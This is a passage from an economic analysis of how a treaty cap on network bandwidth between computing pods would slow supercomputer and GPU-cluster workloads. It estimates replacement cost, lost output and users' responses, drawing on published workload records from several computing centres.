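If that group takes 5% of the hours instead of 10%, and the unaffected group grows to match, K falls to 1.47. At 15%, K rises to 2.37. A 10% simulator error in the tenfold slowdown only moves K to between 1.82 and 2.02, the same effect as misjudging the group's share by just over one percentage point.

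K changes by about 0.1 if there is a 10% relative error in either the slowdown or the share of machine time that depends on the network. Simulators often come within 10% of measured run times, at least at normal network speed, but few centres know their share to within 10%.

Using K also assumes that the centre wants the same mix of results as before. If it keeps that mix and buys no more machines, it produces 1/1.92, or 52%, of its previous output of each kind of result. If it instead gives each group the same hours as before, the first group loses nothing, the second loses 9% of its output and the third loses 90%. Weighted by the original hours, total output falls by only 11%. The loss is therefore 48% or 11%, depending on how the centre shares out its machines.

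### Who uses the machine time

Job counts are a poor substitute for machine-hours when averaging slowdowns. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs that a single project used to develop medical language models. Jobs on 17 or more machines made up 3.3% of all jobs but took 73.3% of GPU time. If those jobs slowed tenfold and the rest did not slow at all, K would be 7.6, whereas weighting by the number of jobs would give 1.3.

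The same problem affects a figure from Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the US research centre NERSC. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues found in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) that 85% of 75,703 GPU jobs in one month each ran on a single machine. The other 15% could still have taken most of the machine time.

National centres publish better data. ARCHER2's *Current System Load* breaks down the 4.0 million node-hours that the UK's national supercomputer delivered in September 2026. VASP, which simulates materials atom by atom, used 20.6% of them. Half the node-hours went to jobs on 1,024 cores (eight nodes) or fewer, and a quarter went to jobs on about 48 nodes or more. Jobs accounting for about three quarters of the node-hours would therefore each fit within a 48-node pod.

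But the centre could not identify the software behind 16.2% of the node-hours. About half of the machine's users ran such software, and their runs were larger than average, so this unidentified share may be more sensitive to the network than the rest.

IN2P3, a French computing centre for particle physics and astrophysics, is at the other extreme. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) covers all 44.7 million of its 2024 jobs. Jobs in the main partition, which each run on one machine, used 96.6% of the processor time.

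NERSC's *N10 Workload Analysis* reports an intermediate figure for a machine older than Perlmutter, on which jobs using 256 or more nodes took 41% of node-hours. The table shows how much capacity each centre would need if the listed work slowed tenfold and everything else ran as before.

| Centre | Work that slows tenfold | Share of machine time | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN2P3 | everything outside the main partition | 3.4% | 1.3 |
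| ARCHER2 | unidentified software | 16.2% | 2.5 |
| ARCHER2 | runs on about 48 machines or more | 25% | 3.3 |
| NERSC, older machine | jobs on 256 nodes or more | 41% | 4.7 |
| SAKURAONE | jobs on 17 machines or more | 73.3% | 7.6 |

These scenarios are pessimistic because a large job is not always sensitive to bandwidth, as the Grok trace showed. Still, the table shows that a slowdown measured on one centre's programs does not necessarily apply to another centre.

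Commercial AI clusters have yet another mix of work. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) analysed six months of work on an Alibaba cluster with 155,410 GPUs. Serving users made up 54.6% of the workload, batch inference 21.6% and training 19.5%. The paper calls this a distribution of job types but doesn't say whether the figures are shares of jobs or of GPU-hours, and the Japanese cluster shows how much that can matter. The data also exclude the initial training of the largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters.

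GPU time labeled "training" can include a large share of inference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose initial training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning then ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs, or 7.1 million GPU-hours. In that phase, 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generated answers for every GPU that updated the model, so more than half of the GPU time across both phases was inference. Applying the slowdown of initial training to both phases would mean using the wrong figure for about two thirds of the GPU-hours.

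GPU clusters also do a good deal of work outside AI companies. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that over ten days on a university cluster, chemists reserved 38.2% of GPU time, chemical and biological engineers 22.7%, and computer scientists 4.9%. A cap on AI hardware there would mainly affect scientists, though we can't infer from a department's name how its programs communicate.

### What the records leave out

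Most of these records describe who ran what, on how many processors and for how long. The IN2P3 data have no field for network traffic. The jobs in them mostly read and write files on shared storage, so a cap that also covered the links to storage could slow even jobs on a single machine. Cochard and Simon include the bytes each job wrote to disk but warn that nobody checked this field during the year.

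On Perlmutter, the GPU counters measure traffic between GPUs in the same machine and traffic over PCIe, which connects each GPU to the rest of the machine. Cankur and colleagues could not have used these counters to isolate traffic between machines, because PCIe can carry data for both the processor's memory and the network card.

Alibaba's public trace makes it hard to link network traffic to individual jobs. Each job record covers one machine, so a job on 2,000 GPUs has to appear as many records, and the field that identifies the job is empty in 89% of them. Small requests in the records therefore don't mean that the cluster has little need for a network, even though *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that 78.4% of records request one GPU and only 0.7% request more than eight. Network data are in a separate hourly table. Li and colleagues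 could show that machines running only training had the most traffic, but not how much traffic each job produced.

The Japanese cluster recorded traffic at each network card once a minute. In a job on 64 machines, the busiest port averaged 22.6 GB/s over a minute, against a nominal 100 GB/s for both directions combined. A fourfold cut could slow the job even though it would leave capacity above that average, because training sends data in bursts much shorter than a minute, as Konishi and colleagues point out. If the port ran at full speed 22.6% of the time and was idle otherwise, the cut would lengthen the transfers to 90% of the original run time. The job would not slow down if the transfers overlapped perfectly with computation, and would take 1.7 times as long if they did not overlap at all.

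Under a drastic cap, run time depends almost entirely on the number of bytes, so the bursts hardly matter. A centre could get most of the data it needs by reading each network card's byte counter at the start and end of every job, as long as it also knew which traffic would cross a pod's edge. Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, has released language-model training logs together with traffic data from the cluster's network, so public data of roughly this kind exist for at least one type of work.

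### Buying replacement machines

The simplest estimate of the economic loss is the cost of replacing the missing capacity. If a centre costs $100 million a year to run and needs 1.92 times its present capacity, the replacement costs $92 million a year at present prices. This is an upper bound on the loss if the centre can buy the machines and they restore the same results, because the centre could choose to forgo some of the work instead.

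Idle machines could reduce the cost, but busy centres have few. ARCHER2's *SP Report 2Q25* (2025) gives utilisation of 91% for April to June 2025, so using every remaining hour would allow K to rise only to 1.10. Jobs on IN2P3's main partition reserved only 69% of the processor time but 95% of the memory, so many of the free processors could not have taken another job.

Estimates of spare capacity can also conflict. Li and colleagues report that jobs claimed 93% of Alibaba's GPU capacity, while Zhang and Liao calculate from the public trace that demand was 43% of supply. The first figure leaves enough spare capacity for a K of 1.08, and the second for a K of 2.3. The second is probably too optimistic, because the trace's job records seem to miss much of the earlier demand. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), which analyzes the same trace, could match job records to only 58.8% of GPU-hours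 over the whole period, and the match rate improved sharply around day 108 of 185.

Even claimed capacity is sometimes idle. The median online service at Alibaba used 6% of its GPUs' computing units, partly because service owners hold machines in reserve for peaks and failures. If a cap slowed such a service by 10%, its owner might need no extra machines most of the day. K would then overstate the loss, because using K means assuming that machine-hours rise in proportion to run time.

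### Savings on the network

A buyer of new machines can weigh the savings from a cheaper network against the cost of extra capacity, as Livermore did. The two published figures for the network's share of cost use different totals. Bonato and colleagues give roughly 20%, a figure from earlier work by Cottier and others on the cost of training frontier models, which can include more than buying the machine. Taffet and colleagues give up to 25% of a supercomputer's price.

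If the centre could save the entire cost of the network, the cost of the same output would change by a factor of K·(1 − n), where n is the network's share of the total cost. With K at 1.92, the factor is 1.54 for a share of 20% and 1.44 for 25%, so the centre would still pay about 50% more. The real saving is smaller because pods need fast internal links and the capped links still cost money.

A mild cap can instead leave a buyer better off. Bonato and colleagues estimate that going from 800 to 1,600 Gb/s nearly doubles the cost of a 4,096-GPU cluster's network but shortens an iteration of their Llama 70B job only slightly. If the faster network made up 20% of the cluster's total cost, a cap at 800 Gb/s would save a new buyer nearly 10% of that total, a net gain as long as the slowdown stayed below about 1.1. These network costs come from list prices and earlier studies, so they are only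 a rough guide to what a large buyer would pay.

The owner of an existing machine has no such saving, but should still not add the price of the now useless network equipment to the cost of replacement machines. The equipment was valuable because it made the machine faster, and the cost of replacing that lost speed is already counted.

### Results that extra machines cannot restore

Replacement cost is meaningless if adding machines does not reduce the slowdown. With a strict limit on traffic between pods, the 2.8 km global forecast would take up to 15 hours on a pod of 64 machines. A weather service that bought ten more pods could produce ten more forecasts, but each would be just as late.

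The loss in such a case is the difference in value between the old result and the best one still possible. The service could go back to a 9 km grid, which still finishes in time, so it would lose only the benefit of the finer grid. That benefit might be small on most days and very large before a flood.

If a late result still has some value, the loss depends on how fast the value fades. Suppose a result is worth V today, and this halves every H years. A delay of D years then costs

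loss = V·(1 − 2^(−D/H))

A one-month computation that slows tenfold finishes nine months late. If the result is a commercial AI model whose value halves every year, it loses 41% of its value during the delay. A calculation in basic physics with a half-life of ten years loses 5%, and a forecast for tomorrow loses all its value. The same slowdown can therefore cause very different losses, even when the results were equally valuable to begin with.

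V is hard to estimate for research because nobody sells the results. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (2026) includes a cost-benefit analysis of the British supercomputer and a chapter on what UK science would lose without national supercomputing. Such a valuation cannot simply be scaled down to estimate the loss from a cap, because the loss may not be proportional to the capacity removed. If a cap removed a tenth of a centre's capacity, the centre would cancel its least valuable projects first, and the loss would be less than a tenth of the total. But if the cap stopped only the largest simulations, which no other machine can run, the loss could be more than a tenth.

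### Dropping, rewriting or shrinking the work

Users will choose the cheapest response available to them. Let C be what a program's machine time costs now, V the value of its results, and E the cost of a rewrite that reduces the slowdown from S₁ to S₂. If the machine time has other uses worth C, the loss is the smallest of

(S₁ − 1)·C, E + (S₂ − 1)·C and V − C

The first is the cost of buying more machine time, the second of rewriting the program and the third of giving it up.

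In the $100 million centre, the work that slows tenfold uses machine time worth $10 million a year. Buying replacement capacity costs $90 million. If the results are worth $30 million, giving up the work loses a net $20 million. If a $5 million rewrite reduces the slowdown to 2, the loss is $15 million in the first year and $10 million a year after that. Using the replacement cost as the estimate would then overstate the loss sixfold in the first year and ninefold in later years.

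Rewriting is practical for programs that many people share. According to NERSC, 10 programs made up half of its workload and 50 made up 84%, while more than 600 others made up the remaining 16%. If rewriting each program took one programmer-year, rewriting half the workload would take ten programmer-years, but rewriting the last 16% would take more than 600. DeepSeek could justify a large engineering effort because it had one very expensive program.

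On the same figures, a centre that measured the slowdown of its 50 main codes would still have no measurements for 16% of its work. If that work could be anywhere from unaffected to ten times slower, K would be uncertain by 1.44, which is more than the whole increase in the example. NERSC's analysts found that many of its codes use similar algorithms, so benchmarks could stand in for some of the untested codes, though differences in placement and message size can make similar algorithms respond differently to reduced bandwidth.

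Sometimes users can avoid the extra machine-hours without rewriting anything. Suppose the slow tenth of the work consists of jobs on 100 machines each. Under the bandwidth cap, each job takes ten times as long and so uses ten times the machine-hours. If the user instead runs the job on ten machines inside one pod, it still takes at most about ten times as long, but it uses no more machine-hours than before the cap, as would be the case under a node cap. The centre runs ten such jobs side by side, and K falls from 1.92 to 1.02.

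The delay to each user is the same in both cases, but the centre has almost nothing to replace. A pod cap can therefore cause serious delays while total output hardly changes. This is true only if the job fits in the memory of ten machines and its users have enough separate jobs to fill the remaining machines.

### Scarcer computing

Calculating replacement cost from current prices works for a single centre that buys in a large market. If every centre under a treaty needs more machines at once, the price of computing rises, and making enough chips may take years. If the treaty also limits chip production or sales, some centres may be unable to buy machines at any price, and replacement cost is no longer an upper bound on the economic loss.

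Part of a price rise is a transfer from users to the owners of the machines. Suppose users of slowed programs rented 10 million GPU-hours at $2 before the cap. They now need 11 million, and the price rises to $2.50, so their bill goes from $20 million to $27.5 million. Of the extra $7.5 million, $2.5 million pays for the additional hours. The other $5 million comes from the higher price of the original 10 million hours, and it goes to the owners. A government that adds up users' bills would count this $5 million as a loss, although the economy is no poorer for it unless the owners are abroad. Users whose programs the cap does not slow also pay the higher price.

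The price could also fall. A cap that made very large training runs impractical would free the chips developers now use for them, and lawful users might be able to rent those chips cheaply. Whether the price rises or falls overall depends more on the rest of the treaty than on any slowdown.

### Comparing the errors

The table varies one assumption at a time for the $100 million centre. Except where stated, the centre buys replacement capacity, which costs $92 million a year.

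| Uncertain quantity | Range | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold slowdown, 10% simulator error | 9 to 11 | $82–102 million |
| Share of work that slows tenfold | 5 to 15% | $47–137 million |
| Tenfold slowdown, wrong by a factor of two | 5 to 20 | $42–192 million |
| Saving on a new machine's network | 25% to none | $44–92 million |
| Value of the slowed work, if users may give it up | 1.5 to 10 times its cost | $7–92 million |
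| Slowed jobs can run on a tenth of the machines | yes or no | $2–92 million |

The simulator's 10% error has the smallest effect on the estimate, but that figure applies to normal network speed. Under a severe cap, the error could reach a factor of two and would then matter more than the uncertainty in the workload share. Better workload records would therefore improve the estimate most under a mild cap, while a severe cap also requires the analyst to count the bytes that cross the capped boundary.

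Errors in the share of work affected and the size of the slowdown also multiply. Replacement costs $22 million if 5% of the work slows fivefold, but $287 million if 15% slows twentyfold. Neither figure accounts for how users might respond. If the affected jobs can run on fewer machines and their users can wait, the centre's extra cost stays at about $2 million in both cases, and the remaining loss is the value of the users' waiting time.
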